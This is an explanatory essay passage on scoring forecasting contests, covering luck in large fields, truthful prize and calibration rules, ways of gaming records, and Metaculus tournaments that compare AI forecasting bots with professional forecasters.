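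Luck matters even more in a large field. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. The amount ranged from almost nothing for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

In one-on-one comparisons, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities beat one with 10-point errors 87% of the time. But the most accurate contestant never won the whole tournament, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

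Suppose a contest has 100 events, each with a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 0.25. Someone who picks 30% or 70% at random averages a worse score, 0.29, but beats the perfect forecaster if at least 61 of the 100 forecasts happen to lean the right way. The chance of that is about 1.8% for one such contestant, but with 100 of them, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 83%. Adding more perfect forecasters doesn't help, because they all get the same score.

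The result depends on the best contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestants 15-point errors, the more accurate ones were more likely to win, but the winner was still often outside the most accurate handful. His main model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read much of the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them would score well by luck.

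Aldous suggests that the Good Judgment Project's method of picking superforecasters deserves scrutiny for this reason. The superforecasters remained accurate after they were picked, which removes much of this concern, but the winner of a single tournament has no such record.

### Forecasters who call the extreme event

People often build reputations by predicting one extreme event, such as a crash that nobody else expected. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that being right about such an event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a model and find that it fits two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from *The Wall Street Journal*. People who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions, according to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, NYU Stern's summary of the research.

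In the growth example from the previous section, careful forecasters report the average of the public expectation of 2% and their private signal. Suppose others overreact and report their signal alone. If growth turns out to be 4%, half of the overreactors will have predicted at least 4%, compared with only about 2% of the careful forecasters. If the two types are equally common, about 96% of those who predicted at least 4% are overreactors. Over all years, the overreactors' expected squared error is 1, twice that of the careful forecasters.

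A prize for the best call of the year would therefore tend to go to the worse type of forecaster. This might also help explain why the better-known experts in Tetlock's study were less reliable, if some of them became famous for a bold prediction that came true. The argument doesn't apply to someone who is consistently accurate about ordinary events.

### Can gamed forecasts make a better average?

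Exaggeration can improve an average, as in the earlier example with nine forecasters, because averaging honest forecasts gives shared information too much weight. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) showed that this happens when forecasters with both shared and private information compete to make the closest numerical forecast.

Something similar can happen with probabilities. Suppose the two forecasters who believed 80% and 90% both started from even odds and then found independent evidence. Their beliefs correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, which combine to 36 to 1, or about 97%. If the contest drives both of them to report 100%, the average of their reports is closer to 97% than the honest average of 85% is. (It would still be a terrible forecast under the logarithmic score, which makes the loss infinite if the event doesn't happen.)

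If both forecasters had relied on the same news report, the right answer would instead be near 85%, and the gamed average would be badly overconfident. AI systems that search the same web pages are probably closer to this case. A reader who knows where the evidence came from can choose between 85% and 97% if the forecasters report honestly, but not if both report 100%.

In reply to Lichtendahl and colleagues, Witkowski and colleagues point out that some methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform a simple average in practice and can make use of honest reports. Some exaggeration may benefit organizers who can only take a simple average, but those who can choose the method have more to gain from honesty.

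### Prizes that reward honesty

Paying every forecaster according to a proper score could solve the problem, but one large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer than many small payments. Witkowski and colleagues therefore looked for a rule for awarding a single prize under which honesty is each forecaster's best strategy, whatever the others report. Such a rule is strictly incentive-compatible if any dishonest report gives a forecaster a lower chance of winning than an honest one.

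They prove that no rule can achieve this without using chance. Consider one question and hold the other entries fixed. Without randomness, a forecaster's report has one of four results: she always wins, she never wins, she wins only if the event happens, or she wins only if it doesn't. Among five possible reports, from 61% to 65%, at least two must therefore have the same result, say 62% and 64%. A forecaster who believes 62% then has the same chance of winning if she reports 64%, so honesty isn't strictly better. More questions allow more results, but still finitely many, while she could hold infinitely many beliefs.

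Their first solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n forecasters and one event, it works like this:

1. Give each forecaster a score S, equal to 1 minus the squared gap, so that higher is better.
2. Start everyone with an equal chance of winning, 1/n.
3. Adjust each forecaster's chance by (1/n) × (her own S − the average S of the others).
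4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The adjustments add up to zero, so the forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 100%. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of comparing each person with the average of the rest, which Metaculus' Peer score also uses.

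The forecaster who believes 80% again faces a rival who reports 90%. The table shows her chance of winning as she sees it.

| Her report | If the better score wins | With ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

The subtraction in step 3 matters because dividing each forecaster's score by the total instead can reward a dishonest report. The total depends on what happens, and in this example the forecaster's chance of winning would be 52.5% with an honest report and 52.9% if she reported 70%.

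ELF also works for several questions, even if they are linked. The organizer averages each forecaster's chances of winning over all the questions, which is equivalent to picking one question at random and holding the lottery on it. But the winner is chosen almost at random, because with n forecasters nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

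The second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better forecaster has a higher chance in each lottery, so with enough independent questions the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. The organizer can also rank everyone by the number of lotteries they won. The organizer must wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing any winners, because a forecaster who knew she was behind would have a reason to gamble.

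But I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are independent. If many questions depend on one election, a forecaster who needs the most lottery wins may again prefer a bet that improves her chances in all of them at once. ELF avoids this problem but rarely picks the best forecaster. No rule can solve both problems in every case, because 20 questions that always have the same answer contain no more information about skill than one.

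### How many questions does an honest contest need?

Frongillo and colleagues studied how many independent questions I-ELF (which they call ELF) needs. The table applies their formulas to a contest with 100 forecasters and shows how many questions are enough to be 95% sure that the winner's expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Rule | Questions that are enough |
|---|---|
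| Best score wins, if everyone happens to be honest | 1,520 |
| I-ELF, according to Witkowski and colleagues' proof | 17.6 million |
| I-ELF, according to Frongillo and colleagues' proof | 444,000 |

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a typical contest might need far fewer questions. But 0.1 is a generous margin, equal to the difference between a good score of 0.15 and the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. With a margin of 0.01, all the figures would be 100 times larger.

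The new proof improves on the earlier one because the number of questions it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters, rather than to its square. Frongillo and colleagues also show that I-ELF can't do much better than this in large fields. If one of n forecasters is perfect and the many others are always completely wrong, the perfect one has a 2/n chance of winning each lottery, while each of the others still has a chance of almost 1/n. Unless there are many questions, at least one of the others will probably win more lotteries than the perfect one by luck.

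They compare these requirements with Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, which they say had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. That is the number of possible pairings of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games, so the shortage of data is much worse than their figure implies.

Frongillo and colleagues reduce the number of questions needed by tolerating slightly dishonest forecasts. They use a family of machine-learning methods called Follow the Regularized Leader, which pick a winner at random but give forecasters with higher total scores a better chance. In a common version, each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηT), where T is her total score and η is a small number that the organizer chooses. If η is 0.1, a forecaster who leads a rival by 50 points is about 150 times as likely to win, but her answer to any one question changes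 those odds by at most about 11%.

Because each answer has such a small effect, a forecaster gains little by gambling on it. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report far from her true belief gives her a worse chance of winning than some other report would, and the organizer can choose how much deviation to tolerate. The number of questions needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it would if everyone were honest. The proof assumes that forecasters consider the questions independent, so it doesn't rule out gambling on one election's outcome across a whole set of related questions.

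## Can a forecaster look calibrated without knowing much?

A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day will pass a calibration test, as Marinovic and colleagues note, even if she knows nothing else about the weather. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate how little this proves with a place where it rains every other day:

| Forecaster | Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Reliability term | Brier score |
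|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the frequency | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the pattern but is too cautious | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The cautious forecaster fails the test, but she is much more useful than the one who always says 50%.

Forecasters often publish calibration charts as evidence of skill. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, reproduce one from the American site FiveThirtyEight, which had made 107,962 forecasts of about 10%. The predicted events happened 9% of the time. Readers can learn more from a calibration chart if it shows how many forecasts were made at each probability. A forecaster with many well-calibrated forecasts near both 10% and 90% must have separated likely events from unlikely ones, though perhaps only because the questions were easy.

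### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated whatever the weather, without knowing even the long-run frequency of rain.

She needs the randomness because the weather might depend on her forecast. Suppose it rains whenever she gives rain a chance below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Her forecasts below 50% and her forecasts of 50% or more would then each miss the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. If she draws her forecast at random, the weather can depend on her past forecasts and on the odds she sets for the draw, but not on the result of today's draw.

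Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the proof as a game:

1. An imaginary opponent, Nature, chooses the weather to make the forecaster look as badly calibrated as possible.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and report it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over a long period she would be calibrated, apart from the rounding.
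3. The minimax theorem says that in such a game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomize, a player can guarantee as good an average result without seeing the opponent's plan.
4. Some random method must therefore keep her calibrated against any weather.

Foster and Hart's paper on forecast-hedging gives a simple method for looking calibrated without knowing much. Suppose a forecaster has said 60% on 50 days, of which 33 were wet, and 70% on 40 days, of which 27 were wet. That is 3 more wet days than expected at 60% and 1 fewer at 70%. Today she chooses between the two forecasts at random, saying 60% with a chance of one in four and 70% with a chance of three in four. The imbalance at 60% is three times as large, so she risks making it worse only a third as often. If it rains, she will either increase the imbalance at 60% or reduce the one at 70%, and if it stays dry,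 the reverse is true. In both cases, the expected increase and the expected reduction roughly cancel.

If any group is exactly balanced, she uses that group's forecast. When forecasts are in steps of 10 points, a variant of this method keeps the average calibration error to about 5 points in the long run. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster looks only at her past record.

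They suggest that this might help explain why superforecasters and FiveThirtyEight are well calibrated, though they don't claim that these forecasters do it deliberately. It wouldn't explain the superforecasters' better resolution.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test, however sophisticated, that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and rarely fails someone who reports the true probabilities. The argument is the same. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass by reporting them, so by the minimax theorem she can also pass without knowing them.

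*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) studies tests that can fail a forecaster at any time, based only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. It also considers a contract that pays an expert in advance and punishes her if she later fails the test. If every informed expert would accept the contract, an ignorant one will too, even if she judges it by its worst case.

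### What would expose an ignorant forecaster?

These results assume that the tester won't rule out any pattern of weather. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and colleagues that considers only patterns a forecaster could learn from data. The forecaster has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies sharply, and an uninformed forecaster can't pass.

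Restricting the possible weather does not always help the tester catch an ignorant forecaster. According to Olszewski and Sandroni, such a forecaster can still pass if the tester knows that each day's chance of rain lies within some range, such as 20% to 60%. But their proof fails if the tester knows that the chance is never close to 50%. If a coin toss determined whether the climate had a 20% or an 80% daily chance of rain, the chance of rain on the first day would be 50%, and the tester would reject that forecast outright.

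A tester could also require the forecaster to hand over her whole method in advance, including what she would say after weather that never occurs. Tests of this kind can expose an ignorant forecaster, but Foster and Vohra warn that doing so may take an extremely long time. An AI developer could in principle meet the requirement by handing over a frozen system.

Keeping the test secret helps only if the forecaster can't anticipate it. If she knows how likely the tester is to choose each test, she can prepare for that mix of tests, but no single method passes every possible test.

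The minimax theorem shows that a winning method exists, but running it may take an impractical amount of computing when the test is hard. Foster and Hart's simple method beats the ordinary calibration test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra, however, designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on an ordinary computer.

For a leaderboard, the most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. The test in Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) groups days by what all the forecasters said. On days when one says 40% and another says 30%, the frequency of rain can't match both. If such disagreements keep occurring, at least one forecaster will fail. An informed forecaster is certain to pass in the long run, and an ignorant one tested alongside her will fail under nearly all patterns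 of weather, in a technical sense of "nearly all".

A proper score also works well for comparing forecasters, but Foster and Vohra point out that it can't show whether a single forecaster is good unless we know how predictable the events were. A Brier score of 0.20 would be excellent for events close to coin tosses but poor for near-certain events such as sunrise.

### Repairing a record with bad forecasts

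A forecaster can also repair her record more crudely, by making new mistakes in the opposite direction. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with a weak test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 100% whenever her past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% whenever their average matches the frequency of rain.

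Suppose it rains every other day, starting on the first, and a forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% on every dry day and 0% on every rainy day. Over time, her Brier score approaches 1, the worst possible. But her average forecast approaches 50%, which matches how often it rains, so she passes a calibration test that compares only those two numbers.

She would fail a proper calibration test, because it never rained when she said 100%. But she could adapt the trick. Suppose she has made 100 forecasts of 70%, and 82 of the events happened. She then gets 20 questions about events that she correctly believes have a 10% chance. If she forecasts 70% for all 20 and two happen, 84 of the 120 events will have happened, which is exactly 70%.

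| | Honest forecasts of 10% | Relabeled as 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her 70% forecasts that came true | 82% | 70% |
| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.072 | 0 |
| Brier score on the 20 new questions | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Brier score on all 120 questions | 0.150 | 0.210 |

Her calibration is now perfect, but her forecasts for the 20 events use nothing she knew about them. Her Brier score is the same as if she had been unable to tell any of the 120 events apart. Organizers could look for this trick by checking whether a forecaster's new errors tend to offset her old ones.

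A weather forecaster can fix her calibration honestly. When she is about to say 70%, she can instead report how often the events she previously put at 70% happened. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers her Brier score by at least its reliability term, whatever the weather does. A rival who sees her forecasts in time can make the same correction and outrank her.

Better calibration can still lead to worse decisions if people keep correcting for the old forecasts' errors. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to order more than its forecasting model predicted. When a more accurate, calibrated model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the team adjusted.

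### Calibration measures that don't reward lying

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) asked whether a calibration measure could avoid rewarding such tricks. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them, as with a proper scoring rule. The measure should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks towards zero as her record grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error doesn't. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads still scores 0.25.

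Their main example repeats three events: a fair coin toss, something that certainly won't happen, and something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. If 55 of 100 tosses come up heads, her 50% forecasts look slightly off. A dishonest one also says 50% for the toss. If it comes up heads, she says 50% for the impossible event, and if it comes up tails, she says 50% for the certain one. Exactly half of the dishonest forecaster's 50% forecasts then come true, so her calibration is perfect, but her Brier score is 0.167, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.083.

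Haghtalab and colleagues found that every existing measure they examined, apart from proper scores, could strongly reward misreporting. They proposed a measure that averages the calibration error over random selections of the forecasts, where each forecast has a 50% chance of being included. Forecasters gain little by using one forecast to offset an error in another, because a selection often includes one without the other. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

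Even when a forecaster submits everything before seeing any outcomes, older calibration measures can reward her for hiding what she knows. If she always states the average, all her forecasts fall into one large group, and chance affects large groups less than small ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) presents a measure that entirely removes the incentive to lie in this setting.

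Their measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), works like this:

1. Pick a dividing line between 0 and 1 at random, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each part, add up the stated probabilities, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the total number of forecasts.
4. Average over all possible dividing lines.

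If the events are independent, the expected result is the error measured against the true probabilities plus a term for chance, Σp(1 − p)/T², where p is each event's true probability and T is the number of forecasts. Honestly reporting the true probabilities reduces the first term to zero, but the second doesn't depend on the reports.

Suppose each of 100 events is equally likely to have a 40% or a 60% chance, and the forecaster knows which. The table shows her expected scores:

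| Measure (lower is better) | Honest forecasts | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term of the Brier score | 0.0048 | 0.0025 |
| ATB | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The reliability term gives a better score to the forecaster who hides her knowledge. ATB doesn't, but it hardly rewards knowledge either, because both forecasters are calibrated. ATB can therefore replace an ordinary calibration measure, but not the Brier score.

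ATB's guarantee also depends on the questions being independent. If two questions each have a 50% chance of resolving yes but always have the same answer, a forecaster can lower her expected ATB from 0.25 to 0.226 by reporting 40% and 60% instead of 50% on both. Linked questions can also undermine contests designed to reward honest forecasts.

The choice of calibration measure can also affect which AI model looks best. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found that some common measures can reverse the ranking of models when the number of groups changes, while a truthful measure gave more stable rankings.

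Truthful calibration measures are harder to design for forecasters who see outcomes as they go. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even if the events are independent.

They illustrate the problem with a run of bad luck. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads on each of ten coin tosses, then forecasts ten events she knows are certain. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses come up tails. If she then says 50% for each certain event, half of her twenty 50% forecasts come true. A measure that prefers this record rewards her for lying in that rare case, and she can be honest in all the others. The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order of the forecasts.

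Gokul and colleagues take an ordinary calibration measure, subtract an allowance for bad luck and add a small Brier penalty. Under the resulting measure, reporting one's true beliefs comes extremely close to being the best strategy as the number of forecasts grows.

An organizer can avoid most of these problems by ranking forecasters with a proper score and using calibration only to diagnose their errors. Collecting all forecasts before any outcome is known also prevents forecasters from choosing later forecasts to offset earlier miscalibration.

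### Choosing which forecasts count

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to answer honestly, but it doesn't stop her from choosing which questions to answer. Suppose a site asks 25 easy questions, about events with a 5% chance, and 25 hard ones, about events with a 40% chance. Ann knows all the probabilities and answers everything. Beth answers only the easy questions and says 10% each time. Beth's expected Brier score is better, 0.050 to Ann's 0.144, even though Ann's forecast is more accurate on every question they both answer.

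Easy questions also let a forecaster gamble. If Beth answered 20 of them and said 0% each time, she would have a 36% chance of a perfect score. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem in finance, where fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a large loss.

Forecasters can also wait until the answer is nearly clear. In the Good Judgment Project, untrained people working alone did about as well in the last week of a question as superforecaster teams did in the first week. A table that ignored timing would make the two groups look equally good.

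A vague claim such as "a serious risk of recession" can't be scored, because nobody can say whether it was too high or too low. Proposals to track public statements have to deal with this problem before they can score anyone. When forecasts are numerical, such errors can be measured. Foster and Vohra quote a blog post in which Tetlock reported that optimistic experts had given a 65% probability to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists had given 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

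Forecasters who keep their own records can leave out failures. Minding Our Way's *Calibration tools & perverse incentives* describes a blogger's habit of pausing before writing a prediction in a private book, to check that the belief behind it is real. This is a good habit, but a less scrupulous forecaster could use the pause to leave out predictions that might look bad.

Deleting a forecast after the outcome is even more effective. Suppose 12 of 20 forecasts at 70% come true. If the forecaster deletes three of the eight failures, her success rate rises from 60% to 71% and her Brier score improves from 0.250 to 0.208. Proper scores such as the Brier score penalize mislabeling events, but they don't protect against this kind of deletion.

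### What the remedies leave open

The table compares Ann and Beth under different rules. It assumes that the average entrant scores 0.06 on the easy questions and 0.26 on the hard ones, and that Beth says 50% if she has to answer a hard one.

| Rule (lower is better) | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions answered | 0.144 | 0.050 |
| Difficulty adjustment: subtract the average entrant's score on each question | −0.016 | −0.010 |
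| Penalty: count each skipped question as 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.150 |
| Fixed set: everyone answers every question | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Difficulty adjustment, a version of which ForecastBench also uses, puts Ann ahead, but the result depends on who else answers. If mostly experts attempt the hard questions, the average there might be 0.24 instead of 0.26, and Ann would get no credit for matching it. Forecasters can also look for questions that others have answered carelessly. That takes some skill, but the skill may not carry over to other questions.

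If skipping a question scores 0.25, a forecaster never expects to lose by answering honestly, because an answer of 50% would score the same. If skipped questions instead receive the average entrant's score, anyone who expects to do worse than average should skip. A stiff penalty for skipping, however, hurts specialists and people with little time, and the easiest way to avoid it is to copy the consensus.

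Time-weighted scores deal with late entry by averaging over every day a question is open. Suppose Ann says 50% for 80 days, then reads decisive news and says 98% for the last 20 days, and the event happens. Her average score is 0.200. If Beth enters after the news and also says 98%, her average over only the days she forecast is 0.0004. Filling in her missing days with 50% raises her average to 0.200, the same as Ann's. Filling them in with the consensus would give her credit for other people's work.

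Time-weighting also rewards attention. A bot that reads the news every hour can outscore a person with better judgment who checks once a week. To compare judgment, an organizer could ask everyone to forecast at the same time, but that wouldn't show who updates well.

A fixed question set with a common deadline prevents entrants from picking easy questions or waiting for news. If the organizer also keeps the forecasts, entrants can't delete their failures. But the organizer's choice of questions still influences who wins, and a developer can still enter many versions of a bot and hide the ones that do badly. With five independent 50-50 questions, 32 versions can cover every combination of 0% and 100% answers, so one of them is certain to get a perfect score. The developer can then publish only that version's record, without altering any forecasts. The organizer can require each team to name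 its main entry in advance, but this works only if the organizer can tell which entries belong to the same team.

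## Have AI forecasters improved while being ranked?

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions by the same deadlines. Since the series began in the third quarter of 2024, developers have competed for public ranks and prize money. In mid-2025 the ten best bots together did clearly worse than a team of professional forecasters, and a year later the two teams had almost the same score. But AI companies also released much better language models in that time, which would have helped the bots even if nobody had ranked them.

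### How the tournaments work

A developer writes a program that reads each question, searches for news, asks one or more language models for a forecast and submits the answer without human help. Developers may change their programs during the season.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 297 scored questions and 173 bots. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots and competed for $50,000, while Metaculus ran the rest. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Some questions required a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Others required a number or had several options.

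Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. They had three days for each one and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of the three days, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them.

### How the points add up

Metaculus ranks the bots by Peer score, their logarithmic score relative to the rest of the field, and counts only the forecast standing when the question closes. Suppose three bots forecast the same event:

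| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

Each column sums to zero. The bot in the middle gains either way, because the other bot that is wrong loses more than the one that is right gains.

Bots are ranked by the sum of their Peer scores, and a skipped question adds nothing. This keeps bots from reaching the top through luck on a few questions, but it also means that a bot that tends to beat the field gains by answering as many as it can. In spring 2026, Preseen-Chestnut had a slightly higher average than Preseen-Atlas, 18.26 to 18.25, but finished fifth to Atlas's second because it answered 228 questions to Atlas's 290. Another bot, futuresearch, had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

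The sum also gives developers of weak bots a reason to skip questions on which they expect their bots to do worse than the field. One developer tried this in the second quarter of 2025, according to survey answers published by Metaculus. The bot skipped yes-or-no questions whenever its model's forecast was above 50%, because it had done badly on those before, and later it stopped answering multiple-choice questions. The developer regretted both decisions because rivals had earned points by answering correctly.

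To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score. It combines each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and calculates

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 75%, the bots score −22.3. If the event didn't happen, they score +47.0. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −1.25, the figure is about 99%.

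Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. Otherwise the team would include bots that had been lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

### The bots against the professionals

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
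| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is derived from the p-value that Wilson reports for the summer. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in fall 2025, but Wilson lists no comparison with professionals for that season.

The apparent decline during the first year may be noise. The intervals overlap so much that the bots' true score could have been about −15 all along, as Metaculus pointed out at the time. The questions had also become harder for bots. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and Wilson and Bash report that numeric and multiple-choice questions were introduced in the first quarter of 2025. In the next quarter, the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple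 choice. The professionals may also have improved. Those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.

Chance is unlikely to explain the bot team's 18.8-point gain between mid-2025 and spring 2026, which is about four times its standard error if the questions were independent. Multiple-choice questions became rarer, but this explains little of the gain. If the mid-2025 questions had matched the spring's mix of types and the team had scored the same on each type, its overall score would still have been −18.7. On yes-or-no questions alone, the team improved from −14.8 to −2.5.

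The further change from spring to summer was less than a point, and Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for it. The bots could still be several points better or worse than the professionals.

Although the teams' average scores were nearly equal, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions in spring. A split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and they caught up on average by avoiding some of the professionals' worst misses.

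Individual bots did less well than the team. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately in spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with all ten in mid-2025 and only four in summer 2026. This ranking also uses summed scores, so it partly measures how many questions each forecaster answered. Preseen-Chestnut averaged more points per question than six of the ten professionals, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Combining bots also improved their scores against the professional team, from −4.51 for the top bot alone to around −2 for teams of two to ten bots.

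Other results point the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete together on about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. But all the tournament questions resolve within months. Though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, its *Not So Fast* reasonably argues that these short horizons limit what the tournaments can show.

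### Better models or better engineering?

A bot consists of a language model and the program around it, called scaffolding. The scaffolding determines what to search for, how to prompt the model and how to combine its answers.

Metaculus keeps the scaffolding of its own bots nearly constant. Each bot searches for news, gives its model a prompt of about thirty lines, runs the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast. The model has to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve No or Yes. The prompt has changed little since 2024, apart from additions to handle new types of question. If these bots improve, a better model is the most likely reason.

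| Season | Rank of the leading plain house bot |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th of 55 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th of 44 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st of 45 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 |

Until mid-2025, a developer could nearly win by giving the newest model a simple prompt. In fall 2025, a house bot with a more elaborate search still came tenth. Spring 2026 was the first time no house bot reached the top ten.

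The ranks exaggerate the change somewhat because the field grew. The share of outside bots that beat every house bot is a better measure, and it still rose sharply, from one of 54 in the second quarter of 2025 to 17 of 111 in spring 2026. Outside developers had learned to get more out of the models than the standard prompt does.

But some of their lead probably came from newer models. Developers could switch models during the season, while the house bots stayed the same. Among the ten highest-scoring outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey, nine used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. None of the twelve best house bots did, and the leading one ran GPT-5.1.

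In a review of its earlier analyses, Metaculus (2026) estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 Peer score points per question each month. Scaffolding also improved scores. In fall 2025, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolding beat plain bots by 5 to 11 points, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of model progress.

The 18.8-point gain against the professionals can be roughly divided between better models and better scaffolding. The midpoints of the two seasons are about nine months apart, so better models alone should have added around 8 points. Better scaffolding could plausibly account for the other 11, but the estimate for scaffolding comes from five bots that Metaculus singled out for doing well, so it probably includes some luck. Scaffolding was also already helping in mid-2025, when the winner beat the leading house bot by about 2 points per question. The gain itself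 is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 28 points. A reasonable guess is that models and scaffolding each contributed half, though a two-to-one split either way would also fit the data.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a slightly lower value for specialized engineering. He writes that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind systems built for forecasting. At 0.9 points a month, six months is about 5 points.

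Spending more on computation can also improve a bot without a new model or prompt. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question. If the two levels were equally good and the eight comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 256 attempts, but the comparisons aren't independent because they all used the same questions. Prize money could raise accuracy by making it worthwhile to pay for more computation. In the second quarter of 2025 few developers used o3, then the best model for forecasting, because it was expensive.

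Metaculus ran one bot on GPT-4o every season, so that bot's rank gives a rough measure of how much the others changed. It fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, then to 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The other bots had clearly improved, but the fall overstates by how much. By the last season, 42 of the 96 bots were Metaculus's own, many with newer models. New entrants start with zero points, which puts them ahead of any bot with a negative total. The GPT-4o bot may also have become less accurate as its knowledge went out of date.

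### What the developers say they did

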